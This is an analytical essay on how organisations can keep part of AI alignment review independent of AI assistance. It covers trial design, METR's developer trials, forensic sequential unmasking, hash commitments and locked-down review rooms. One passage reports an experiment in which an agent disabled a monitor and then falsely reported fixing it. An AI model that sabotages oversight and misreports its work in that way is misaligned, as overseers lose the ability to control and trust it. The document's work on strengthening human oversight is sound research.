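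A small team would do better to randomise items within each reviewer, as NeurIPS does with papers. Each reviewer is then compared with herself, so differences in skill between reviewers matter much less. The team can also show each flaw to some reviewers with AI and to others without it, so that easy and hard flaws are balanced between the two conditions. In the simplest case, ten reviewers and 58 planted flaws would be enough. If every reviewer reads all 58, half of them with AI, and each flaw goes to five reviewers with AI and five without, the trial has 290 readings an arm. At six minutes a transcript, the 580 readings would take 58 hours, plus the time spent on sound items and real ones. The result would hold only for those ten people and for flaws like those 58, and it would depend on the reviewers not using chatbots for the half they are supposed to read alone.

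## What working without AI costs: refusals, time and missed errors

A trial that compares each alignment reviewer's work with and without AI requires every reviewer to do half of her items without it, and some may refuse. Refusals badly damaged a trial of how AI tools affect software developers' speed, which METR (2026) reported in February. The developers were writing code, not reviewing, but the design was much like the one an alignment team would use, since each developer did some tasks with AI and others without it.

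### METR's second trial

In METR's first trial, which ran from February to June 2025, AI slowed developers down. Fortune reports that the trial had 16 developers and that they had expected AI to speed them up.

The second trial started in August 2025, with newer AI tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. The 57 developers had a median of ten years' experience and worked on their own open-source projects. They submitted descriptions of tasks they intended to do, METR randomly assigned each task to "AI allowed" or "AI disallowed", and the developers recorded how long each one took. The data cover more than 800 tasks.

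| Developers | Change in time per task when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The estimate for the returning developers changed from a slowdown to a speed-up, though both intervals from the second trial include zero effect. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up by early 2026, but it calls these data very weak evidence of how much.

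The main problem in METR's study was that developers did not want to work without AI. More developers than before declined to take part because they would have had to do half their work without it. Of those who took part and answered a survey, 30% to 50% said they were withholding some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. Some were also less likely to finish tasks that METR had assigned to the condition without AI, and one finished none of them.

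METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so the refusals could be due to lower pay, developers' higher expectations of AI, or both. Based on its interviews and surveys, METR believes the expectations mattered more, and it may be right. The trial data can't separate the two causes because everyone in the second trial got the same rate. Randomly varying the rate between developers would have made that possible.

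One developer's comment suggests that money was only part of it. This person avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand, adding, "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed." The developer avoided these tasks even though, at $50 an hour, doing one by hand would have earned $1,000, compared with $100 with AI.

### How the tasks that matter most drop out

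A developer has ten tasks. AI would save her 10% of her time on seven of them and 80% on the other three, an average of 31%. She submits the seven and keeps back the three because she might have to do them without AI. METR randomises only after she has chosen, so the tasks in the two arms are still comparable and the trial correctly finds a 10% saving, but only for the tasks she submitted. A larger trial would still find 10%, with a narrower confidence interval. There is a similar effect if the developers who gain most from AI refuse to take part at all.

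Unfinished tasks bias the comparison in a different way, because developers abandon them after learning whether they can use AI. Random assignment makes the two arms alike at the start, but the tasks that get finished can still differ between them. Suppose each arm has ten tasks. Eight take 2 hours with or without AI, and the other two take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. The true averages are 2 hours with AI and 5.6 without. If developers in the arm without AI give up on the two long tasks, the finished tasks average 2 hours in both arms, and AI appears to save no time.

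METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the time AI saves. It adds that the selection seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. The bias may also be modest because people are not very good at predicting where AI will help, so the tasks a developer dreads doing by hand may not be the ones where it helps most. The developers in the first trial expected to be faster with AI but were slower. *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025) compared programmers debugging with and without a language model. Its results on time were inconclusive, with some sign that the model helped on the easier tasks.

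Alignment reviewers who can choose which transcripts to read without AI will probably choose short, clear ones and leave the long, complicated ones to their tools. Besides biasing estimates, this would leave no independent check on the transcripts where a shared blind spot is most likely to matter. A laboratory could still truthfully report that it reviewed 10% of its transcripts without AI, even if those were the easiest ones.

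### The cost in time

The extra time that an unassisted share takes depends on two numbers. If s is the share of items and k is the time an item takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI, then, compared with doing everything with AI:

extra time = s × (k − 1)

For a share of 10%, METR's estimates imply small costs. Developers' own impressions imply enormous ones.

| Basis for k | k | Extra time for a 10% share |
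|---|---|---|
| First trial | 0.84 | −1.6% |
| Second trial, new developers | 1.04 | 0.4% |
| Second trial, returning developers | 1.22 | 2.2% |
| The same, most favourable end of the interval | 1.61 | 6.1% |
| The developer who expected 20 hours instead of two | 10 | 90% |
| Staff at Anthropic, in informal polls | 12 | 110% |

In METR's later study of AI use inside Anthropic, employees estimated in October that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because employees had put little effort into answering. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. The trial that covered March 2025 had found a slowdown, but the two results are not directly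 comparable because the survey measured value rather than speed and most of its respondents had not been in the trial. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group it looked at, and METR suspects that they had the earlier gap between perception and measurement in mind.

Nobody has measured k for alignment review, and it surely varies with the item. A reviewer may lose very little time by reading one short transcript without AI, but could lose much more when checking a long research codebase. For work like that, the METR estimates probably understate the slowdown because they leave out the tasks people refused to do by hand. A laboratory can easily measure k by timing its reviewers on items it chooses. The reviewers' own estimates would probably exaggerate the time lost, making the unassisted share harder to defend in a budget meeting.

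### Choosing the items, paying the reviewers and counting what they leave undone

One of several other designs METR is considering gives every developer fixed tasks, so they can't withhold the ones they dislike. This is less realistic, since developers normally choose what to work on. An alignment team would lose much less realism, because someone else often decides what a reviewer reads. The team can draw items from the whole pool, record the list, and only then assign each item to a condition. The reviewer learns the condition when she opens the item and can't swap that item for another.

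METR also suggests shorter and more intense trials, possibly with higher pay, to improve compliance. Reviewers may well tolerate one week without AI more easily than an open-ended obligation. Assigning each person to do all their tasks either with or without AI would stop them from choosing between tasks, but METR expects this to increase refusals and make real effects harder to detect.

Questionnaires and records of ordinary work, which METR is also pursuing, avoid refusals because nobody has to stop using AI, but they are a poor substitute for a trial. The *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warn that voluntary adoption of AI creates severe selection bias, and call random assignment the only credible way to estimate what access to AI causes. In METR's experience, random assignment is not enough if volunteers control what enters the trial.

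Unlike METR, an employer can make unassisted review part of the job. It should pay for the hours the work takes and lower the reviewer's quota accordingly. Payment per item would cost an honest reviewer money whenever k is above 1, and would reward anyone who secretly used a chatbot. Workload was a common excuse for breaking the rules at ICML.

Some reviewers will still leave items unfinished, and the organisation has to count these as results. In a hypothetical trial, each arm reviews 100 items with one seeded flaw in each. The assisted reviewers finish every item and miss 30 flaws. The unassisted reviewers finish 80 items and miss 20 of the flaws in them. If the organisation counts only finished items, the unassisted reviewers look better, with a miss rate of 25% against 30%. But the flaws in their 20 unfinished items also went uncaught, so that arm failed to catch 40 of its 100 flaws.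 The organisation can only estimate how the unassisted reviewers would have done if they had finished every item. Their miss rate would have been between 20%, if they had caught all the flaws in the remaining 20 items, and 40%, if they had caught none.

### Are unaided reviewers simply worse?

Review without AI may be a waste of money if people working that way are bad at finding flaws, and on some tasks they are now clearly worse than the AI. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), 475 online workers checked 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The workers could search the web but had no AI assistant. They were right 75.1% of the time individually, and 80.6% of the time when a majority vote decided each sentence. An AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time. Answers were scored against labels from high-quality human raters,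 so the AI agreed with those raters more often than the workers did.

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites controlled trials in which human reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors or weaknesses inserted into a manuscript, and training helped little. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst 30. The human trials used different papers and errors, and Litvak did not measure false alarms, but the gap is large enough that the best system probably finds more errors than the average unaided reader.

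AI review is also cheap. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how AAAI-26, a large academic AI conference, produced an AI review of each of 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under $1 a paper. A dollar pays for 72 seconds of a person's time at METR's lower rate. In a voluntary survey, participants rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, most strongly on identifying technical errors, though they also thought the AI reviews were somewhat more likely to contain technical errors themselves. These ratings are opinions, and the survey had no known errors to check them against.

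The best evidence on the other side comes from *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (2025), in which Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours with a published social science paper, its data and its code to reproduce selected results, find coding errors and propose further tests. Some teams could not use AI, some could use ChatGPT as they liked, and the "AI-led" teams had to do everything through ChatGPT without reading the paper or the code. An error counted as major if it could affect the paper's claims.

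| Average per team | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found | 1.36 | 0.63 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found | 1.42 | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Minutes to reproduce the results | 79 | 92 | 175 |
| Minutes to first major error | 147 | 129 | 192 |

The unaided teams found more than twice as many major errors as the assisted ones and were no slower to reproduce the results, though the times include only teams that succeeded, the same defect as in METR's finished tasks. Checking the code behind a research claim resembles alignment review, and assistance apparently made people worse at it, possibly because they followed ChatGPT's suggestions instead of searching for errors themselves. In an exploratory comparison, the assisted teams that used ChatGPT less found more errors.

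The finding is less reliable than the averages suggest. It appears only among teams that used the statistics package Stata, not among those that used R. Brodeur and colleagues compared human-only and AI-assisted teams on nine outcomes, and this was the only clear difference. If AI had no effect on any of the nine, and the outcomes were independent, there would still be about a one in seven chance of at least one p-value as low as the 0.017 they found.

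The models are also old, since teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2024. The journal version, *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026), calls the AI-led result a likely lower bound on what AI can do. Alizadeh et al. have since found that two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, can reproduce a large share of social science findings on a benchmark of 221 tasks. Reproducing a result is easier than noticing that the code behind it is wrong, but an assisted team today would have a much better assistant. The trial therefore supports the narrower claim that an assistant can make competent people less thorough when it is poor at the task.

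Giving reviewers a better AI assistant doesn't guarantee that they will add anything to its work. In 2024 OpenAI's critique model CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but according to Jain and colleagues, a person working with it did no better than the model alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments, and Jain and colleagues conclude from it that people find it harder to add anything once the AI is the better judge. The objection to unassisted review is therefore a strong one. Where the AI is already better at a task, an organisation that replaces an assisted review with an unassisted one should expect to miss more flaws in the item under review.

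### What a weaker reviewer can add

An unassisted reviewer may still be worth having as a second check, because the joint-miss formula implies that a less accurate judge who makes different errors can catch what a better one misses. Jain and colleagues provide some of the first measurements of this for AI outputs. The AI fact-checker reported its confidence in each verdict. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of unaided people was right 71.3% of the time. Using the people's verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%, which is about 30 more correct verdicts.

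Help from AI raised the figure further, to 91.3%, but only when raters saw just search results and passages quoted from web pages. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did better when the AI was right but significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled.

These results allow a rough estimate of r, the correlation between the raters' errors and the AI's. On the 280 sentences, individual unaided raters were right 71.3% of the time when the AI's verdict was right and 61.5% when it was wrong, so r was about 0.10. With the quoted evidence, the figures were 79.3% and 64.0%, and r was about 0.17. The errors became slightly more alike, but the raters still corrected at least as many of the AI's mistakes. An organisation should therefore look first at how often its reviewers are right on items that the AI gets wrong. Reviewers can be inaccurate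 even when r is low, and high overall accuracy may come from agreeing with the AI where it was right. Over all 1,918 sentences, r was probably higher, because people and AI both found the low-confidence sentences harder.

Adding more AI reviewers is an easier way to get reviewers who make different mistakes, and it works up to a point. In Litvak's test, all the systems together caught 93 errors, 22 more than the best one alone. But *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a panel of nine AI judges whose errors were so alike that the panel was worth about two independent votes. By the usual formula for averaging correlated votes, this implies a correlation of about 0.44, and adding judges of the same type could never raise the panel above 2.3 votes. The seven errors that every system in Litvak's test missed were all places where he had deleted information from a paper. People might have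 noticed some of these omissions, but he didn't test any people. AI systems can sometimes notice omissions too, as Claude Mythos Preview did when it commented on the missing training-gaming test.

Sending people only the items on which the AI is unsure, as Jain and colleagues did, uses their time efficiently but leaves the AI's confident errors uncorrected. Their figures imply that the AI made about 236 errors, about 125 of them on sentences where its confidence was above the threshold and no person's verdict counted. In alignment review, the main worry is a confident error that the AI shares with the system under review, so at least some of the items people review without AI have to be chosen at random.

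None of this helps if the reviewer cannot follow the material. Suppose she can't tell a sabotaged training script from a sound one and flags half of everything at random. If the AI has missed 10 flaws among 1,000 items, she flags five of them along with 495 sound items. Her flags don't make an item any more likely to be flawed, even though her errors are completely independent of the AI's. If she instead passes everything she can't follow, she catches nothing.

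The value of a reviewer's flag depends on the share of flawed items she flags divided by the share of sound items she flags. Her flag multiplies the odds that an item is flawed by this ratio. A reviewer who flags 40% of flawed items and 10% of sound ones has a ratio of 4, so her flag raises the probability of a flaw from 1% to about 4%, which is useful even though she misses most flaws. A reviewer who flags half of everything has a ratio of 1, so her flag leaves the probability at 1%.

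An organisation should use seeded items to measure the ratio separately for each type of material, because a reviewer may be good at reading transcripts but struggle with training code. Where the ratio is low, practice may help. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, unaided raters from the same pool improved from 75.1% to 82.7% between the first and third rounds, though some of the gain could have come from weaker raters dropping out. By then the quoted evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence made them significantly worse on the hard sentences. More time or a specialist may also raise the ratio. For a reviewer who still can't follow the material, the quoted evidence suggests a compromise, in which an AI shows her the relevant lines of a log or program but not its verdict. This is still assisted review, however, and it fails if the AI misses the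 line that matters.

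## Recording a judgment before the AI suggestion appears: forensic, medical and laboratory cases

One person can review an item first without AI and then with it, if she records her own verdict before seeing the AI's. Her first verdict then counts toward the unassisted share, at least by the minimal definition, and she can still use the AI's verdict to catch what she missed.

The order matters because people find it hard to disregard an opinion they have seen, even a worthless one. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* reports an experiment in which participants compared an unknown offender's face with candidate matches. They judged a candidate to look more like the offender when told that the software had given that candidate a high similarity score, although the researchers had assigned the scores at random.

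### How the procedure works

Suppose the item is a transcript in which an agent has edited a company's monitoring code.

1. The reviewer opens the raw transcript, with no AI summary, score or highlighting.
2. She enters a verdict (sabotage or not), her confidence in it, and her reasons, citing the lines she relies on.
3. The system time-stamps the entry and locks it, so that nobody can edit it.
4. The system displays the AI suggestion.
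5. She gives a final verdict. The system stores it as a second entry, with her reason for changing her mind or for not changing it, and leaves the first entry as it was.

The confidence figure later shows whether the AI overturned a firm opinion or a guess. The reasons matter because a reviewer can be right by accident, for example by calling a transcript sabotage because of a harmless line while missing the harmful one. If the last step required a reason only for changes, leaving a wrong verdict alone would take less work than correcting it. It is fairer to ask for a reason whenever the reviewer and the AI disagree, whether or not she changes her verdict.

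### Proving that nobody altered the entry

Only people who trust a company have reason to believe a time-stamp on its own server, since whoever runs the server can change both the entry and the time. A cryptographic commitment lets an outsider check the text without trusting the company. It relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length (64 characters for the widely used SHA-256). Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same string.

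When the reviewer locks her entry, the system computes its hash and publishes the hash or sends it to an outsider, such as a regulator. A year later, the company hands over the entry and the outsider computes the hash again. If the two hashes match, the company has not altered the entry since releasing the first hash.

Short entries need an extra precaution. If an entry contained only a known item number, one of two verdicts and a confidence between 0% and 100% in whole numbers, there would be 202 possible entries. Anyone could hash all of them and see which one matched. The system therefore attaches a long random string to the entry before hashing it:

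commitment = SHA-256(random string followed by entry)

The company keeps the random string secret until it reveals the entry.

A matching hash doesn't prove that the reviewer wrote the entry before she saw the suggestion. To check the order, an outsider needs to know when the hash arrived and when the suggestion appeared, and the time of the suggestion normally comes from the company's own log. An outside evaluator could hold the suggestions and release each one only after receiving the hash. Even then, a company that owns the model can usually generate a similar suggestion whenever it likes, so the reviewer could have seen one before writing her entry.

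A dishonest company could also commit to two entries for the same item, one calling it safe and the other unsafe, and later reveal whichever looked better. To prevent this, the outsider can keep a list of the items, accept only one hash per reviewer for each item, and treat any entry the company doesn't reveal as a breach.

### Fingerprint examiners and the order of evidence

Forensic scientists took up this problem before AI reviewers existed, and the Brandon Mayfield case shows why. FBI examiners wrongly declared with "100%" certainty that a fingerprint connected with the Madrid train bombings belonged to Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) describes how the error happened. A computer search of a fingerprint database had picked out Mayfield's print as similar, and the examiners compared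 the two prints side by side without first evaluating each one alone. They knew that Mayfield was on an FBI watch list, and the colleagues who verified the match knew what the first examiner had concluded.

The database search gave the examiners a candidate answer, much as an AI suggestion does in alignment review, and they began to interpret the evidence with that answer in mind. The first examiner had marked seven points on the print from the scene and later reinterpreted five of them to fit Mayfield's print better, according to *Changes in latent fingerprint examiners’ markup between Analysis and Comparison* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2014).

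Linear sequential unmasking is a procedure to prevent this kind of circular reasoning. Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, proposed that examiners analyse the evidence from the scene and document their analysis, with their confidence in it, before they see any print from a suspect. An earlier version let examiners change their analysis afterwards without limit if they documented the changes. Dror and colleagues found this too permissive, because documenting a biased change makes the bias easier to see but doesn't prevent it. They suggested possible limits, such as capping the number of changes or letting examiners add to their analysis but not delete from it. Alternatively, examiners could freely revise tentative judgments, while changes to confident ones would either trigger a blind review by a colleague or be forbidden.

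The confidence rule suits alignment review best. A cap on changes would stop a reviewer from correcting real mistakes and would do little to protect her first judgment, which the system keeps anyway. Sending confident reversals to a second person who knows neither the reviewer's verdicts nor the AI's uses scarce time on the cases where the AI seems to have had the most influence.

Dror and Kukucka (2021), in *Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)*, extended the method from comparisons to all forensic decisions. The examiner still starts with the evidence itself, then sees other information in an order based on three criteria: how strongly it could bias the examiner towards a conclusion, how open it is to interpretation, and how relevant it is to the task. Quigley-McBride and colleagues turned these criteria into a worksheet with ratings. They give the rankings from a fingerprint database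 4 out of 5 for biasing power, the same as another examiner's decision about the same material.

For a transcript, this suggests that the reviewer should first read the agent's commands and the resulting file changes, then the instructions it had received. The agent's own account of its work should come late, and the AI's score and other reviewers' opinions last. In the sabotage experiment by Treutlein and colleagues, an agent disabled a monitor and then reported having fixed it, so a reviewer who read the report first would have started with a false explanation. Dror and colleagues note a similar difficulty with handwriting and voice samples, where the meaning of the words can bias an examiner who only needs to study their form.

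This order is harder to follow when the evidence isn't neatly separated. *Decision-making at the crime scene*, a review of research on crime scene examination, says it is unclear how investigators could follow the expanded method in practice. Reviewing a large research codebase may present the same difficulty, since a reviewer can hardly judge the code without knowing what its authors claim it does.

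### What examiners change after seeing the answer

Ulery and colleagues measured how much fingerprint examiners revise their first analysis. They gave 170 practising examiners 22 pairs of prints each, drawn at random from a pool of 320. The software first showed only the print from an unknown person. The examiner marked its features, including minutiae (points where a ridge ends or splits), and judged whether the print was good enough to use. If it was, the software displayed the comparison print and recorded every later change to the first analysis.

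Examiners had added or deleted minutiae in 90.3% of the cases where they declared a match. In the study's only false match, the examiner had added almost all the corresponding minutiae after seeing the comparison print. A record of the first analysis could have alerted a supervisor to that case, but an alert triggered by any change would have gone off for nine in ten matches. The size of the change seems a better signal, though a single error is weak evidence for a rule.

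Many of the changes led to the right answer. Examiners had judged some prints good enough only to rule a person out, not to identify anyone. When the comparison print came from the same finger, they still declared a match in 26% of these cases. A rule against such reversals would have blocked these correct matches. The study can't show whether working in this order prevented any errors, because no group saw both prints from the start.

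Fingerprint laboratories have adopted the practice of analysing a print before looking at a possible match. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI Laboratory put more emphasis on this order partly in response to the Mayfield case. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* describes an automated database that shows examiners a candidate print only after they complete their analysis. The organisation running it is also considering hiding the software's similarity scores and shuffling the candidates. The software would still choose the candidates, just as an AI tool may choose which transcripts reach a reviewer who then works without AI help.

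### Radiologists who answered before the AI

The closest test of the full procedure comes from veterinary medicine. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) gave 19 veterinary radiologists the same 40 X-rays of dogs and asked which of 33 findings each one showed. An AI tool estimated the probability of each finding and flagged those at 60% or above. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output together with the X-ray. The other eight had to answer first, and could then look at the AI's output and revise their answers.

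| Final diagnoses | AI shown at once | AI shown after a first judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Correct, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Correct when the AI was right, less disputed findings | 96% | 94% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong, less disputed findings | 62% | 66% |
| Agreement among radiologists (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) | 0.55 | 0.49 |
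| Images on which they called the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

Radiologists who answered first agreed less with the AI, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The overall difference is small but probably real (p = 0.04 on a one-sided test). The separate results for right and wrong advice are much less certain. When the AI was wrong, answering first gave a four-point advantage, slightly smaller than its standard error of about 4.5 points, if one combines the errors reported for the two groups. The evidence that the flags themselves had an effect is stronger. A flag raised the chance that a radiologist reported a finding by 24 percentage points when she saw it immediately, and by 11 points when she had answered first.

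The radiologists who saw the AI's suggestions from the start also agreed more with one another. This could be a sign of correlated error, which may matter more for alignment review than the small difference in accuracy, but people also agree more when more of them are right.

Those who recorded a diagnosis before seeing the AI's suggestion changed only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, or about 5% of those on which they had disagreed with the AI. Disregarding the AI made them less accurate than they could have been, since it was right 94% of the time and they were right about 90% of the time. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people disregard advice that arrives late because reopening a finished diagnosis takes effort.

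An organisation can avoid much of this loss by treating the reviewer's first judgment and the AI suggestion as separate votes and sending disagreements to another person, rather than relying on the reviewer to combine the two opinions. With radiologists like these, about one finding in eight would need a third opinion. The proportion should be lower in alignment review if flaws are rarer and reviewers raise fewer false alarms, but nobody has measured it.

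Answering first did not seem to take longer. Both groups spent about 190 seconds per image on average, but the estimate is imprecise, and the true difference could be a minute either way. In alignment review, even a little extra time per item would add up, because the procedure requires an unaided reading of every item, not only a 10% share.

### When a first attempt makes people use the AI more

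A recent online experiment points the other way. In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) gave 130 people in Britain two puzzles that tend to produce a quick wrong answer, the bat-and-ball problem and the Monty Hall problem (whether to switch doors in a game show). One group had no AI, the second could open prepared ChatGPT responses from the start, and the third could open them only after a chance to answer alone.

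| Group | Correct answers | ChatGPT responses opened, per person |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 33% | none |
| AI available from the start | 49% | 0.63 |
| AI available after a first attempt | 67% (38% at first) | 1.33 |

The people who tried first consulted ChatGPT about twice as often as the group that had it from the start, and they solved more puzzles (p = 0.029). Hussein Keke and colleagues compared three pairs of groups without adjusting for the number of comparisons, and a simple correction would raise the p-value to 0.087. The people who tried first also got a second look at each puzzle, which may help even without AI. Another group that answered twice without ChatGPT would have shown how much the second look helped.

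ChatGPT's responses in this experiment were always correct, so consulting them more could only help. The result therefore doesn't show whether making a first judgment protects people from bad advice. Results from Fogliato and colleagues suggest that it offers modest protection but also leads people to ignore good advice.

The two experiments differ too much for me to be sure why making a first attempt encouraged one group to use the AI and the other to ignore it.

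A likely reason is that the puzzle-solvers were laypeople who had just struggled with a question, while the radiologists were experts who had finished a familiar task. The form of the help may also matter. A good explanation of a puzzle lets the reader check the answer, whereas a red triangle beside a diagnosis shows only that the software's result differs. If so, an AI suggestion that quotes the suspicious lines of a transcript should lead reviewers to change more wrong verdicts than a score alone would.

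Earlier experiments with laypeople had mixed results. According to a summary by Fogliato and colleagues, Green and Chen found slightly better predictions when people answered before seeing an algorithm's recommendation, and Buçinca and colleagues found that people who answered first relied less on wrong advice. The same summary reports that an earlier experiment by Fogliato and other colleagues showed no difference in the algorithm's influence or in performance. On this evidence, a laboratory should record judgments first to preserve an independent opinion, but shouldn't count on better final verdicts.

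### Measuring how far a suggestion moves a reviewer

When reviewers give numerical scores, the usual measure of influence is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Suppose a reviewer rates a transcript's suspiciousness at 3 out of 10, the AI suggests 7, and she settles on 5. The weight is (5 − 3) / (7 − 3) = 0.5, so she moved halfway towards the AI. A weight of 0 means she ignored the suggestion, and 1 means she adopted it. The weight is negative if she moved away from the suggestion, and exceeds 1 if she overshot it.

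The formula fails when the AI's score equals her first one, because the denominator is zero. It also exaggerates small movements when the two scores are close. If she starts at 6, the AI suggests 7 and she ends at 8, the weight is 2, though she moved no further than in the first example. An organisation should decide how to treat such cases before it looks at the data. It should also check the weights on individual items as well as the average, because a reviewer who copies the AI on half the items and keeps her first score on the rest has the same average weight as one who always moves halfway to the AI's score.

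With yes-or-no verdicts, the weight on each disagreement is 1 if the reviewer switches and 0 if she doesn't. The radiologists who answered first therefore had an average weight of about 0.05. In the puzzle experiment, the share of wrong answers fell from 62% to 33%, so at least 46% of the wrong first answers became right. If ChatGPT caused all the changes, that would correspond to a weight of about 0.46.

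Whether either figure is appropriate depends on how accurate the AI is relative to the reviewer. If both sets of scores are right on average and their errors are independent, the most accurate weighted average gives the AI a weight equal to the reviewer's error variance divided by the sum of the two variances. An AI whose typical error is half the reviewer's would get a weight of 0.8.

Comparing how much weight reviewers give to right and wrong advice is more informative, and an organisation can do this with seeded items. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) made a comparison of this kind in *Think Before You Accept*. They had an AI model suggest eight revisions to students' writing, four of them deliberately flawed, and compared students who had to justify accepting or rejecting each suggestion with students who only had to choose.

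| Share of suggestions accepted | No reason required | Reason required |
|---|---|---|
| Sound suggestions | 81% | 86% |
| Flawed suggestions | 65% | 41% |
| Difference | 16 points | 45 points |

Students who had to give reasons became much better at telling good advice from bad, even though many of their reasons were superficial. This supports asking alignment reviewers to explain their final verdicts, even when they keep their first one. But the students still accepted four in ten flawed suggestions, and alignment reviewers may face flaws that are much harder to recognise.

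### What the record proves

A locked entry, with reliable times for the entry and for the display of the suggestion, proves that the entry came before that system showed its suggestion. But the reviewer could still have pasted the transcript into another AI chatbot on her phone and typed its answer into the form, so the organisation also needs to block other AI tools during the first judgment. A locked entry also can't reverse any loss of skill from repeated AI use.

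After seeing several hundred suggestions from the same tool, a reviewer may have learned what it usually flags and start to predict its suggestions. Her first judgments would then move closer to the AI's even if she followed every rule. An organisation can watch for this by tracking how often first judgments repeat the AI's mistakes on seeded items. An increase could also have other causes, such as harder items, so the organisation should give some of the same items to people who have never used the tool.

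Recording an initial judgment also doesn't prove that the reviewer tried. A reviewer who knows that help will follow can type "no problem found" and wait. The puzzle experiment reported by Hussein Keke and colleagues shows no sign of this, since people who expected help got 38% right at first, compared with 33% in the group without AI. But the group sizes and spreads imply an uncertainty of about 15 percentage points either way, so a moderate loss of effort could have gone unnoticed. Two puzzles are also a poor guide to how a reviewer will behave after hundreds of transcripts.

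Accuracy alone won't show that a reviewer isn't trying, especially when flaws are rare. In the study by Fogliato and colleagues, only 7% of the possible findings were present, and the form started with every answer set to "no". A radiologist who left the form untouched would have been right 93% of the time, more often than the radiologists who did the work, but would have missed every finding. An alignment review form should therefore have no default verdict.

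### Giving reviewers a reason to try

One remedy is to score the first judgment. The organisation can do this on seeded items. If a reviewer gives a probability q that an item is flawed, and x is 1 for a flawed item and 0 for a sound one, the Brier score penalises her by

(q − x)²

A reviewer's expected penalty is lowest when she reports what she believes, so she gains nothing from sounding more certain than she is. If half of the seeded items are flawed, a reviewer who enters 1% for every item gets an average penalty of 0.49. One who reads carefully and enters 80% for the flawed items and 20% for the sound ones gets 0.04.

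If reviewers know that half of the scored items are flawed, they will sensibly report higher probabilities for everything, including real items, where flaws may be very rare. The organisation then has to adjust these probabilities before using them to estimate risk. It should never score first judgments by how well they match the AI's suggestion or the reviewer's final verdict, because either rule would reward reviewers for guessing what the AI will suggest.

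The other remedy is to withhold the suggestion on a random subset of items. The system selects whether to withhold each suggestion only after the reviewer has locked her entry, so she can't save her effort for the items without one. If she expects the AI to correct all her mistakes whenever its suggestion appears, she benefits from careful work only on the withheld items. Withholding one suggestion in ten would then give her only a tenth of the incentive she would have if she always worked alone, though scoring helps make up the difference.

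Withholding the AI suggestion on some items also makes it possible to measure the suggestion's effect. People sometimes change their minds without any advice. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite a study in which fingerprint experts who saw the same prints twice reached a different conclusion 10% of the time. To separate such changes from the AI's influence, the system should also ask the reviewer to reconsider the items where the suggestion was withheld, still without showing it.

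For example, an organisation reviews 1,000 items and withholds the AI suggestion on 100 of them. Reviewers change their verdict on 15% of the items with a suggestion and 6% of those without. The suggestion accounts for about nine percentage points of the changes, with a 95% interval of roughly four to 14 if the items are independent. If the organisation had shown the suggestion on every item, it would have attributed all 15 points to the AI.

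Withholding a suggestion could let through a flaw that the AI had found. But the organisation only has to withhold it from the first reviewer. Once she has given her final verdict, a colleague can read the suggestion and follow up anything she missed.

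## Locked-down review: examination halls and supervised laboratories

To keep a reviewer from consulting a chatbot before she locks in her first judgment, an organisation has to control her computer, internet connection and workroom, much as an examination board does. In 2026, two large examining bodies cut back on exams taken at home, and a trial published the same year tried to keep 76 people away from language models during eight weeks of laboratory work. Both cases show where such controls fail, although neither involved alignment review.

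### Five layers of control

| Layer | What it stops | What gets round it |
|---|---|---|
| Managed device, on which the reviewer can't install or change software | AI programs and browser extensions on that machine | A second device |
| Network allow-list, which blocks every site not on the list | Chatbot websites and AI features that need an outside server | AI inside the listed sites, or a phone with its own connection |
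| Disabled copying | Pasting a transcript into a chatbot | Retyping the text or photographing the screen |
| Supervised room | A second laptop or a helper | A device small enough to hide |
| No personal phones or wearables | Photographs of the screen, and answers through an earpiece or smart glasses | Anything the reviewer did before she arrived |

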